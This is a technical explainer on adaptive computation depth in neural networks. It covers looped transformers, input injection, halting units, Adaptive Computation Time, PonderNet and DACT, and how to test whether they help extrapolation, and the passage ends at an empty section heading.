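# Learned adaptive computation depth in neural networks, and whether it improves extrapolation

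## Fixed depth, repeated layers and learned stopping

Adaptive computation depth means that a neural network can vary the amount of processing it does from one input to the next. In the learned form, the training that sets the network's weights also trains a small component that determines how much processing each input gets. Researchers want this because easy inputs might need less computation, and inputs harder than anything in the training data might get the extra computation they need.

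A neural network turns an input into an answer by passing a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers using its weights, which training by gradient descent adjusts in small steps, over many examples, to reduce the error. The number of these transformations in sequence is the network's depth. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) treats depth as the obvious measure of how long a network computes. Widening a layer also adds arithmetic, but that arithmetic can be done in parallel, whereas each added layer needs the output of the one before it.

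In a fixed-depth model, the designer chooses the number of layers before training, and every input goes through all of them. *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (Elbayad, Gu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a machine translation system with two billion weights, which is probably unnecessary for translating "Thank you" but applies the same layers to that phrase as to the hardest sentence in the test set.

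Fixed depth limits what transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can compute. Under standard conjectures of complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can recognise every regular language (roughly, every pattern that a machine with finite memory can check) on inputs of unlimited length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a depth growing with the logarithm of the input length is enough. A fixed depth can still be enough for inputs of bounded length. They estimate that 32 layers suffice for strings of 107 symbols, and 80 layers for about 440,000. These figures assume suitable weights, which training may or may not find.

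### Looped models and input injection

A looped model applies one block of layers again and again, with the same weights each time. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of the field, give a general form that amounts to this:

$$h_0 = P(x), \qquad h_t = F(h_{t-1}) \;\text{ for } t = 1, \dots, T, \qquad \hat{y} = G(h_T)$$

Here $P$ turns the input $x$ into a first internal state $h_0$, $F$ is the shared block, and $G$ reads the answer $\hat{y}$ out of the last state. One application of $F$ is one step. For bit strings, *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) uses networks with one layer before the shared block, four layers in it and three after it, so ten steps give an effective depth of 1 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 44 layers. An eleventh step raises the depth to 48 without adding weights, so the number of steps $T$ can be increased after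 training. A fixed-step model is a looped model that uses the same $T$ for every input.

Language models also vary their computation by generating more tokens (the word fragments they read and produce) before they answer, whereas adaptive depth varies the number of steps inside the network.

In the rule above, the input enters only at the start, so $h_t$ has to preserve all information about the problem through every later step. Many looped models therefore feed the input back into the block at each step, which is called input injection. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, do this by addition, $h_t = F(h_{t-1} + h_0)$. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, instead attach a copy of the raw problem to the current state and call this "recall". They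 reasoned that an imperfectly trained block loses or distorts information over thousands of steps, and that a fresh copy at each step makes it impossible to lose the problem.

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, gives a mathematical reason. A loop may settle into a fixed point, a state that further steps leave unchanged. Without injection, the weights alone determine where the fixed points are, and for almost all weights they form a countable set of isolated points. The input can then only affect which of these points the loop reaches, whereas with injection the fixed point can move with the input. The experiments fit this explanation. On prefix sums (output the running parity of a bit string at every position), with training on 32 bits and testing on 512, networks without injection scored 0% in every configuration. On chess and sudoku, where the input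 size stays the same, they kept some accuracy but always scored far below networks with injection.

Results for language models are more mixed. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested randomly initialised 12-layer models and found that every configuration was unstable without input injection. Most became stable with it, but the layout of Ouro, a family of looped language models, stayed unstable. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), injection made training loss worse. Four ways of re-injecting the input all gave a loss of 1.90 to 1.91, against 1.78 for the same model without injection. Those runs were not evaluated on downstream tasks, so they provide little evidence about extrapolation. They do show that injection is an optional part of a looped model's design.

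### Halting units and early exit

When $T$ can vary, a stopping rule sets it. The rule can be a constant, or it can stop the network when its confidence passes a threshold or its prediction no longer changes. These rules need no training. A halting unit, or gate, is trained. It is a small extra output that takes the current state as input at every step and gives a score between 0 and 1 for stopping there. Graves used a single output, while Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, tried both a single linear output and a small two-layer network. Graves's method adds up the scores and stops when the total nearly reaches one. Later methods treat each score as the probability of stopping at that step, given that the network has reached it.

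A network without a loop can also stop early, which is called early exit. Elbayad and colleagues attached an output classifier to each of the $N$ distinct blocks in a translation model's decoder, so that the model could answer after any of them. It defaulted to block $N$ if nothing triggered an earlier exit. *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?* (2026) formally defines an exit policy as picking a number from 1 to $K$, where $K$ is the maximum depth. A six-block network can therefore stop after block two, but it cannot run a seventh block, because it has no weights for one. A looped model trained with six steps can run a seventh or a seven-hundredth, though looped models can lose correct answers when they run too long (overthinking).

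With distinct layers, each additional block adds new weights and therefore capacity. This makes early exit a serious alternative when the aim is to save computation, but it cannot help with inputs that need more depth than the network has.

### The parity of eight bits

The number of steps an input needs depends on the algorithm. Parity, a common test task in this field, illustrates this. The task is to output 1 if a string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. For example, the string 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 has five ones, so the answer is 1.

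- A serial method reads one bit at a time and flips a running answer at every one. The running answer goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, which takes eight updates.
- A pairwise tree combines neighbours, all pairs at once. The string shrinks from 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 to 1 0 0 0, then to 1 0, then to 1, which takes three rounds.

With 1,024 bits, the serial method needs 1,024 updates and the tree needs ten rounds. Networks can express both. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives a serial program for parity that shifts the string by one place and updates the answer at each step, so $n$ bits take $n$ steps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine by divide and conquer, with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. A single transformer layer can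 compute parity in even fewer steps by summing all the bits at once and then taking the remainder after division by two.

Trained networks seem to fall somewhere in between. Schwarzschild and colleagues plotted one network's output at each of 11 steps on a 40-bit prefix-sum problem. The output settled from the first positions to the last, much as in the serial method, but at an average of three to four bits per step. Graves trained 20 networks at each setting on a 64-element version of parity and found many accurate solutions that took widely varying numbers of steps. He guessed that networks under stronger pressure to finish quickly compute the parity of larger chunks and then combine the results, but he did not examine the networks' internal workings to check.

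A stopping rule that suits one network may thus stop another too early, even if both learned the same task from the same data. The quickest algorithm is also not necessarily the best one. Liu and colleagues found that the shallow shortcuts their transformers learned did poorly on lengths not seen in training.

### Extrapolation and how to score it

Extrapolation means answering correctly on inputs longer or harder than any in training. Extrapolation to longer inputs, also called length generalisation, is the easiest to set up. Kuo and colleagues trained on problems of length below 20 and tested on lengths from 20 to 60. Chess puzzles isolate difficulty, since the board always has 64 squares. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on 600,000 puzzles with a difficulty rating under 1,385 and tested on puzzles rated above it. Mazes combine input size and difficulty, because a bigger maze is a larger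 input and usually has a longer solution.

Running more steps than in training is a separate matter, because a looped model that saw many different step counts in training can improve with extra steps and still be within its training range, as Le and colleagues point out. For a long time, researchers rarely tested adaptive depth on extrapolation. Bansal and colleagues reviewed the earlier work in 2022 and found that most of it used test data from the same distribution as the training data. They singled out PonderNet, a 2021 method with a probabilistic halting unit, for its results on longer prefix sums.

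The usual score is exact match, which counts an output as correct only if every symbol is right. This gets harder as outputs get longer. If a network got each bit right 99% of the time, independently, it would score 67% on 40-bit outputs and under 1% on 512-bit outputs. A steep fall in exact-match accuracy can therefore come from a small, constant error rate per symbol. Chance accuracy also depends on the task. Guessing gets half of all parity questions right, since the answer is one bit, but almost no prefix sums.

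A looped model produces a possible answer at every step, so its accuracy depends on which step one reads. Oracle accuracy counts an input as solved if any step in the tested range gives the right answer. Policy accuracy counts it only if the model's own stopping rule picks such a step. With two inputs:

- Input A: correct at steps 5 to 9, and the rule stops at step 7. It counts towards both.
- Input B: correct at step 6 only, and the rule stops at step 8. It counts towards oracle accuracy alone.

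Oracle accuracy is 100% here and policy accuracy is 50%. A wide gap suggests the block can compute the answer but the stopping rule stops at the wrong step. Low oracle accuracy means no stopping rule could make the model accurate within that range of steps.

Oracle accuracy, however, gives looped models an advantage over fixed-depth ones. Kuo and colleagues check a looped model's answer at every step from 1 to $n + 2$ on inputs of length $n$, but a fixed-depth model gets only one attempt. This matters little when outputs are long, because a lucky match is improbable. With one-bit answers it would invalidate the comparison, since a network that guessed at random for 20 steps would have an oracle accuracy of nearly 100%. Fan and colleagues use "oracle" differently, for a stopping rule that receives the required number of steps in advance and does not search for the best step afterwards.

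### Four claims that need separate evidence

"Looped models with adaptive depth extrapolate better" bundles together four claims, and each needs its own comparison.

1. Sharing weights across steps helps. The test is a looped model against a fixed-depth model of equal depth. On 40-bit prefix sums after training on 32 bits, at 44 layers, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 31.0% for looped networks and 24.8% for fixed-depth ones, averaged over several runs, with standard errors of 2.6 and 1.7 points. That is a modest edge, and neither kind of network solved the task. In language models the answer can depend on the metric. Le and colleagues cite a comparison in which a 12-layer block run twice beat 24 distinct layers on mathematical word problems, 34.3 to 29.3, but was worse at predicting text.

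2. More steps at test time help. Here the weights stay the same and only $T$ changes. With extra steps, the accuracy of Schwarzschild's looped networks on the longer strings rose above 90%, a far bigger effect than that of sharing weights. Even this result includes a stopping rule, because the experimenters read the answer at the step where the network was most confident.

3. Choosing the number of steps per input helps. The right baseline is a fixed-step model with the same average cost, or with the single best step count if accuracy is all that matters. Beating a badly chosen constant proves little.

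4. Learning that choice helps. A halting unit has to beat rules that nobody trained, such as a confidence threshold or a step count computed from the input's length. This is a demanding baseline: in several of the settings that Popescu and colleagues tried, simple confidence rules matched or outperformed learned gates.

The effect of learning when to stop is the hardest to isolate, because a halting unit usually affects training as well as choosing the stopping step. It influences which steps receive the error signal, which changes what the shared block learns. An improvement could come from either. Kuo and colleagues even treat stopping as a training choice in its own right.

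Fan and colleagues trained looped transformers with what they call an "adaptive number of steps" on parity problems of up to about 20 digits, and the models stayed nearly perfect beyond 40. Adaptive step counts are easily confused with learned stopping, but here the experimenters supplied the number of steps for each problem in training, and again at test time for the main results. The network has no halting unit, so the experiment doesn't show whether training could have found those step counts unaided.

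## Adaptive Computation Time: stopping when halting scores add up to one

Adaptive Computation Time (ACT), which Graves introduced in 2016, combines a halting unit with a charge for computation, which discourages long runs. (The name has drifted since. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, lists two recent puzzle-solving models, HRM and TRM, whose "ACT" is a different rule that learns by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning.)

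Graves built ACT for recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a state, a fixed-size list of numbers, from each element to the next. An ordinary recurrent network updates its state once per element. With ACT, it can update the state several times per element using the same weights, so it acts as a small looped model at each element. The network receives the element again at each step, along with a flag that is 1 on the first step and 0 afterwards. The flag distinguishes a repeated step on the same element from the first step on a new, identical element.

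### From halting scores to an answer

Take a single input element. Let $h_t$ be the state after step $t$, and $y_t$ the output the network would give from that state. At every step the halting unit turns the state into a score:

$$q_t = \sigma(v \cdot h_t + b)$$

Here $v$ and $b$ are learned weights, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The network keeps a running sum of the scores and stops at the first step $N$ where the sum reaches $1 - \epsilon$:

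$$N = \min\{\,n : q_1 + \dots + q_n \ge 1 - \epsilon\,\}$$

A sigmoid never outputs exactly 1, so without the small constant $\epsilon$ the network would always need at least two steps. Graves used $\epsilon = 0.01$.

The sum usually overshoots. ACT therefore throws away the last score and puts the remainder in its place, which is whatever the earlier scores left over:

$$R = 1 - (q_1 + \dots + q_{N-1})$$

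The earlier scores and the remainder now add up to exactly one, and they serve as weights $p_t$ in an average over all the steps:

$$\bar{y} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} p_t\, y_t, \qquad \bar{h} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} p_t\, h_t, \qquad p_t = q_t \text{ for } t < N, \quad p_N = R$$

The network outputs $\bar{y}$ and carries $\bar{h}$ to the next element. The same input always gives the same $N$ and the same weights.

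Suppose the scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4.

| Step | Score | Running sum | Decision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | continue | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | continue | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | stop | 0.2 |

The network stops at step 3 with a remainder of 0.2. If the outputs at the three steps were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, it would return 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54. The last output, which has had the most computation, therefore gets the smallest weight. Any third score of 0.19 or more would have given the same result.

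Left alone, Graves expected, a network would compute for as long as it could, to avoid errors. ACT therefore adds a ponder cost to the training loss. For one element the cost is $N + R$, which is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 in the example, and for a sequence it is the sum over all elements. The full loss is

$$\hat{L} = L + \tau\,(N + R)$$

where $L$ measures the error in the answer and $\tau$, the time penalty, sets the price of computation in units of error. The experimenter picks $\tau$ by hand. Graves also capped $N$, usually at 100, and started the bias $b$ at 1, which gives initial scores of about 0.73 and so keeps early training runs short.

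### The gradient of a halting score

Training can't reduce $N$ directly by gradient descent because $N$ is a whole number, and a tiny change in a score almost never alters it, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The remainder $R$ does change smoothly, so ACT lowers $R$ to reduce $N$. Lowering $R$ means raising the earlier scores, and once they add up to 0.99 on their own, the last step is no longer needed. *Adaptive Computation with Elastic Input Sequence* (Xue, Likhosherstov and colleagues, 2023) describes this as minimising the step count indirectly.

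To get the gradient, hold $N$ fixed and raise one earlier score $q_t$ by a small amount. The weight on step $t$ grows by that amount, and since the weights must add up to one, the remainder shrinks by the same amount. Every other weight stays put. The chain rule then gives, for $t < N$,

$$\frac{\partial \hat{L}}{\partial q_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar{y}} \cdot (y_t - y_N) + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar{h}} \cdot (h_t - h_N) - \tau$$

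and for the last score, which ACT discarded, the gradient is zero.

Raising an early score shifts weight from the last step to that step. The first two terms measure how much this shift worsens the answer at the current element and at later ones. The third is the reduction in ponder cost. Training raises the score if the harm is smaller than $\tau$ and lowers it if the harm is larger. According to *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (Figurnov, Collins and colleagues, 2016), the ponder cost pushes the early scores up, while the task loss usually pushes them down because later outputs tend to be better.

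Continuing the example, suppose the right answer is 1, the error is the squared difference, and there is no next element. The derivative of the error with respect to $\bar{y}$ is −2 × (1 − 0.54) = −0.92. The harm is −0.92 × (0.2 − 0.9) ≈ 0.64 for step 1 and −0.92 × (0.6 − 0.9) ≈ 0.28 for step 2. With $\tau = 0.01$, both scores fall and more weight moves to step 3. The second score would rise only with a penalty above 0.28.

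This formula compares only steps that the network ran, so it gives no information about what a fourth step would have produced. The penalty also applies to the last step's weight whether or not the network is close to dropping a step. Cutting the remainder from 0.2 to 0.02 saves no computation, but it moves the answer towards earlier and probably worse outputs.

### Where the cost jumps

The derivation held $N$ fixed, so it fails where $N$ changes. As the first score in the example rises from 0.3 towards 0.49, the ponder cost falls from 3.2 towards 3.01. At 0.49 the first two scores reach the threshold, $N$ drops to 2, the remainder becomes 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, and the cost jumps to 2.51. The answer barely changes, because step 3 had a weight of only 0.01 by then.

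When $N$ falls by one, the remainder resets from 0 to roughly the score of the step that has just become the last one (0.5 here), so the cost drops by one minus that score. An early version of Graves's paper called the cost smooth because it assumed that the remainder resets to 1, which would cancel the fall in $N$. The final version credits five readers with spotting the mistake.

ACT ignores the jumps and uses the gradient above everywhere, as if $N$ were constant. This seems fairly harmless for downward jumps, because the gradient already points the right way and only understates the gain. It is more of a problem for upward jumps. If the third score falls below 0.19, the network runs a fourth step and the cost rises from 3.2 to at least 4.01. The third score has no gradient of its own to prevent this, and because all steps share one halting unit, updates to the first two scores also change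 the third. Figurnov and colleagues nevertheless found that ignoring the jumps did not impede training when they applied ACT to image classifiers.

### Why ACT does not charge for expected steps

A more natural-looking penalty, with no jumps, treats each score $q_t$ as the probability of stopping at step $t$, given that the network has got that far. The overall chance of stopping at step $t$ is then $q_t(1 - q_1)\cdots(1 - q_{t-1})$. These chances form an exit distribution, and the penalty is the average number of steps under it. Graves tried this penalty, but the networks learned to exploit it.

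For example, the network sets the first score to 0.95, just short of the threshold, the next eight to 0, and the tenth to 1. The expected number of steps is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45, but the network runs all ten. Step 10 gets only 5% of the weight in the average, so the network compensates by making its state and output at that step much larger. If they are 100 times larger than at step 1, they contribute 5 units to the average against 0.95, and the tenth step determines the answer while the penalty stays low. ACT's own penalty for the same network would be 10 + 0.05 = 10.05.

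The trick is possible only because ACT averages states. Averaging also assumes that a point midway between two states represents something midway between what they represent. Otherwise, a mixture of a half-finished and a finished calculation might represent neither. Graves gave three reasons not to worry about this. Neural network representations often behave linearly, even under addition and subtraction. Networks also train well under harsher constraints, such as random masking of their units. Finally, as training converges, the weight tends to concentrate on a single step, so there is nothing to blend.

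A later result with image classifiers, described below, goes against the third reason. The averaging may still help, though. In Sapunov's experiments on hard sudoku puzzles, three ACT runs scored between 56.5% and 57.7%, while three runs that read out only the 18th step scored between 44.9% and 63.4%. Sapunov credits the averaging for the narrower range, but the experiment did not separate it from the other effects of ACT.

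### Graves's experiments

Graves tested ACT on four synthetic tasks and one real-world task, with 20 networks for each value of $\tau$. He scored the synthetic tasks by exact match. On each task, the comparison network took one step per element.

In the parity task, the network received a 64-element vector as a single input. Between 1 and 64 of the elements were 1 or −1, and the rest were 0. The network had one layer of 128 units, so without ACT it had only one layer of depth to solve the whole problem. Its mean error was almost 40%, not much better than guessing. With ACT and a penalty of 0.03 or less, mean error was under 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of steps grew about linearly with the number of bits. Some networks with very low penalties used far more steps beyond about 32 bits, which Graves took as a sign of an inefficient algorithm.

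The logic task also required memory, because the result for each input vector fed into the next vector's calculation. Each vector held two bits and a chain of 1 to 10 logic gates to apply in turn. Here and in the remaining tasks, Graves used an LSTM, a recurrent network with built-in memory cells. It got about 20% of sequences wrong without ACT and practically none with penalties of 0.01 or less. The networks with the lowest penalties clustered around 5 or 6 steps, close to the average number of gates. But some used more than ten steps for a single gate, the easiest case, so step counts are at best a rough guide to difficulty, even in networks that solve the task.

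Addition is the clearest case of ACT matching computation to the problem. The network read up to five numbers of one to five digits each and had to output the running total. Training produced perfect solutions at every penalty tested. Steps grew roughly linearly with the number of digits, at close to one step per digit in the networks with the highest penalties, which is what long addition should need.

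ACT helped less with sorting and required much more computation. The network read 2 to 15 random numbers one at a time and then output their positions in sorted order. Error fell from about 12% to about 6% at the best penalty, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation as those without ACT. Most of this computation came in a burst near the end of the input, when the network had nearly all the numbers to compare.

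The task on real data was to predict the next character in Wikipedia text, with an LSTM of 1,500 cells. ACT made little difference to the error. The networks took few extra steps, but they did take some at the spaces between words and more at commas and full stops. They did not take extra steps at random ID numbers in the page markup, where the next character is very uncertain but more computation cannot help. A rule that stops when the network is confident would presumably spend extra steps on the ID numbers, so a learned rule has an advantage over a confidence threshold on this kind of input.

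Graves's results on the synthetic tasks don't measure extrapolation, because he generated test problems in the same way as training problems, with the same range of lengths and difficulties. Later researchers found that ACT performed at chance level on longer parity problems. Graves's results also don't isolate the value of choosing the step count per input, since the comparison networks had only one step. When Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018) reran parity and addition in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, a fixed number of repeats did as well as ACT or better.

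### Sensitivity to the time penalty

The main weakness, which Graves acknowledged in the paper, is that results depend heavily on $\tau$ and there is no good way to choose it in advance, because error and computation are measured in different units. Graves noted that the choice could be principled if both had a known price in money. Without one, Graves searched a grid of values and compared the results.

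Other groups also found that results depend on the penalty $\tau$. *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) reports ten runs per setting on parity. Only a few values of $\tau$ solved the task, and even then results varied widely between runs. Fojo and colleagues solved addition with penalties of 0.01 and 0.005, but not with 0.1, where the network took a single step, or with 0.001, where it took about twelve. Graves, by contrast, solved addition with every penalty he tried. Fojo and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher and list one result per setting, so either the training setup or chance could explain the difference. *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation* (Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2016) tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The best penalty changed when the part of the network that encodes the sentences was replaced, so a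 value that works in one model may not work in another.

The problem persists at larger scale. *LT2* (2026), a paper on looped language models, reports that small changes in the penalty switch a model between stopping after one step on every token and never stopping before the cap, both of which are useless. Similar instability had appeared during the development of Ouro. The *LT2* models use a fixed number of steps throughout pre-training.

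In one set of experiments, though, the penalty had little effect on how many steps ACT took. *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning* (Eyzaguirre and Soto, 2020) added ACT to a network that answers questions about images in up to 12 steps. Without a penalty, the network averaged only 3.2 steps, although Graves expected such a network to compute for as long as possible. Its accuracy was 95.8%, well below the 98.6% it could reach without ACT. On a second set of questions, the network averaged between 1.99 and 2.31 steps for all penalties from 0 to 0.01.

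The gradient suggests why both problems occur. Early in training, the later steps are no better than the earlier ones because the network has not yet learned to use them. The harm terms are then close to zero and $\tau$ dominates, which pushes the early scores up until the later steps stop running. Steps that don't run contribute nothing to the gradient, so it can't reflect any benefit they could have had. Even with $\tau = 0$, a network that stops early at the start of training may keep doing so.

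Sapunov's sudoku experiments fit this account. They used a looped transformer with up to 18 steps and a few extra learned vectors as scratch space. With a halting bias of 0, initial scores are about 0.5 and the network stops after two steps. Only three of nine runs with this start learned the task, without any penalty and across the three scratch-space sizes that later worked reliably. With a bias of −3, initial scores are about 0.05, the network starts by running all 18 steps, and all nine runs solved between 54% and 58% of the puzzles. Graves's recommended bias of +1 starts the network even shallower than a bias of 0.

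Eyzaguirre and Soto mostly left the halting bias at its default, and their ACT networks on the second question set stayed close to the two steps that a zero bias implies. These networks may also have been stuck near their initial number of steps, which would partly explain why changing $\tau$ had little effect on ACT. Confirming this would require rerunning the experiment with a lower bias.

Even with a good initial bias, $\tau$ needs careful handling. In one of Sapunov's runs with the bias at −3, applying a penalty of 0.001 from the first update cut the steps to 3.7 and accuracy to 3.8%. Phasing in the same penalty over the first 20,000 updates gave 57.0% accuracy over three runs, as good as with no penalty, with 34% fewer steps. Starting deep and then trimming does not fully explain this result, because in the runs whose training curves Sapunov plots, the network fell to between five and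 seven steps within about ten updates, despite the low bias, and only later increased its steps again. It is unclear why the network can recover from this drop but often cannot after a zero-bias start.

### Two direct repairs

*Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov, 2017) reformulates the method as a probability model and treats ACT as a rough approximation to it. The number of steps becomes a hidden random variable that follows the exit distribution defined above. A prior favours short runs by multiplying the prior probability by $e^{-\tau}$ for each further step, which subtracts $\tau$ from its logarithm. Training maximises the log-probability of the right answer minus $\tau$ times the expected number of steps.

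Networks had learned to get around this same penalty, but this method samples the stopping decisions during training, whereas ACT averages over them. In the ten-step example above, about 95% of samples would stop at step 1 and answer from there, so a huge output at step 10 could not change their answers. A hard yes-or-no decision has no usable gradient, so training uses the Concrete relaxation, which draws numbers that mostly lie near 0 or 1 but vary smoothly with the score. After training, the network stops at the first step whose score exceeds 0.5 and answers from that step alone.

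They tested it on CIFAR-10 image classification, using networks with 32 and 110 layers, in which the steps are distinct layers rather than repetitions of one block. Over five runs per setting, the trade-off between accuracy and computation was about the same as ACT's. However, the new method's computation penalty has no jumps, and the method is lighter to run at test time because the network no longer has to store a running average. The experimenter still has to choose $\tau$.

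The comparison also tested Graves's third reason for averaging. If training concentrated the weight on one step, an ACT network should do nearly as well under the simple 0.5 rule. The ACT network lost at least 5% accuracy under that rule, whereas the probabilistic version lost almost none. At least in these networks, ACT's answers blended the outputs of several steps.

Eyzaguirre and Soto kept the averaging but changed what goes into it. In their version, DACT, each step gives its own answer $y_t$, as a set of probabilities over the possible answers, and an uncertainty $u_t$ between 0 and 1. The product of the uncertainties so far, $p_t = u_1 u_2 \cdots u_t$, limits how much later steps can still change the result. (This $p_t$ is not the weight of the same name in ACT.) A running answer $a_t$ mixes in each new one:

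$$a_t = p_{t-1}\, y_t + (1 - p_{t-1})\, a_{t-1}, \qquad p_0 = 1$$

The ponder cost is the sum of all the $p_t$. In training the network always runs every step up to the maximum, so the step count never changes abruptly and every uncertainty gets a gradient. Hidden states pass from step to step unmixed, so the method no longer assumes that they can be blended. Inflating a late output no longer works either, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

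Computation is saved only at test time. The network stops once the leading answer can no longer lose. With $d$ steps left, a sufficient condition is

$$P_{\text{top}}\,(1 - p_t)^d \;\ge\; P_{\text{second}} + d\,p_t$$

where the left side is the lowest the leader could fall and the right side is an upper limit on the runner-up. Say the leader has 0.90, the runner-up 0.05, and five steps remain. If $p_t$ is 0.02, the leader keeps at least 0.81 and the runner-up reaches at most 0.15, so the network stops. If $p_t$ is 0.2, the leader could fall to 0.29 and the condition fails. This gives DACT a guarantee that ACT lacks: stopping early never changes the top answer that the full run would have given. It does not guarantee that the answer is right.

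On CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes, DACT's penalty controlled the number of steps as intended. With three runs per setting, DACT beat fixed-step versions of the same network that used similar average computation. Its best accuracy, 98.72% with a maximum of 15 steps, was about 0.1 points above that of the best network without adaptive stopping. The penalty also controlled the number of steps on GQA, which uses real photographs, where lowering it from 0.05 to 0.001 raised the average from 1.63 steps to 3.69. Accuracy stayed between 77.2% and 77.4%, slightly below the 77.5% of a network that always took two steps.

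The drawback is that DACT saves no computation during training. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) makes the same trade-off in a simpler form. Its model runs all its steps and weights their predictions with numbers that add up to one, and the loss penalizes the average step number under those weights. Every weight then has a gradient, but the penalty measures how much the prediction relies on late steps, and the model as built skips none of them.

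## PonderNet and later methods: a probability of stopping at each step

PonderNet, which Banino and colleagues introduced in 2021, also gives every step's weight a gradient. It measures the error of each step's output and averages those errors, whereas ACT averages the outputs first and measures the error of the result. PonderNet must therefore produce a usable answer at every step where it might stop. Some newer puzzle-solving models train the halting unit more directly, to predict whether the current answer is right.

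### The exit distribution

At each step $t$ the network computes a new state, an answer $y_t$ and a number $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1. This number is the probability of stopping at step $t$, given that the network has not stopped before. These numbers give an exit distribution in the same way as in the penalty that Graves rejected:

$$p_t = \lambda_t\,(1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_{t-1})$$

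With a limit of $T$ steps, these probabilities usually add up to less than one, because the network might have continued past step $T$. The PonderNet paper suggests either rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to one, or adding the leftover probability to the last step, which makes it a forced stop. Suppose $T = 3$ and the conditional probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, so 0.2 is left over. Rescaling turns these into 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, while a forced stop gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, whatever the last conditional probability is.

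The table continues the example with a forced stop and made-up losses for the three answers.

| Step | Chance of reaching it | Conditional probability | Exit probability | Loss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.4 | forced | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The expected number of steps is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2, and the expected loss is 0.44.

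The paper recommends running the network during training until the probability that it has stopped exceeds 95%. At test time, there can be any fixed limit on the number of steps, or none.

### The expected loss and the prior

Write $\ell_t$ for the loss of the answer at step $t$. PonderNet minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\,\ell_t \;+\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{g_t}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the exit distribution $p$ departs from a fixed prior $g$. The prior is geometric, with the same conditional probability of stopping, $\lambda_p$, at every step. Without a step limit, its mean is $1/\lambda_p$ steps.

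With $\lambda_p = 0.5$ and a forced stop at step 3, the prior is 0.5, 0.25, 0.25. The divergence in the example is then

$$0.2 \ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.4 \ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.25} + 0.4 \ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.25} \approx -0.183 + 0.188 + 0.188 \approx 0.19$$

The KL divergence comes entirely from the first step, where the network's stopping probability is 0.2 and the prior's is 0.5. At step 2 both are 0.5. The PonderNet experiments weighted this divergence by $\beta = 0.01$, which would raise the total loss here from 0.44 to about 0.442.

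Unlike ACT's ponder cost, this penalty applies to stopping too early as well as too late. A network that always stopped at step 1 would have a divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Banino and colleagues wanted this penalty because it keeps some probability on every step count, so training keeps exploring alternatives. They also point out that the divergence has the same units as the usual classification loss, and that $\lambda_p$ can be read as the inverse of a step count, whereas ACT's $\tau$ has no plain meaning. However, the penalty adds a second setting to choose, $\beta$.

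To see how the expected loss trains the halting unit, raise one $\lambda_t$ slightly and hold the others fixed. The expected loss changes at the rate

$$r_t\,(\ell_t - V_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is the chance of reaching step $t$ and $V_{t+1}$ is the expected loss if the network continues past it. In the example, $V_2$ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the rate is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the first step and 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.32 for the second. Both are positive, so training lowers both probabilities and the network runs longer. ACT compares each step only with the last one that ran. PonderNet compares it with everything that could follow, including steps that the network would rarely reach, and for this it has to run those steps in training.

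The formula also shows what $\beta$ does. If the losses were fixed and the halting unit could choose any probabilities, the best exit distribution would be

$$p_t \propto g_t\, e^{-\ell_t/\beta}$$

With the losses in the example and $\beta = 1$, this gives probabilities of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.40. With $\beta = 0.1$, step 3 gets 98% of the probability. At the paper's value of 0.01, a difference in loss of 0.03 multiplies the odds between two steps by about 20, so the prior matters mainly when steps have nearly equal losses.

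### Averaging losses instead of outputs

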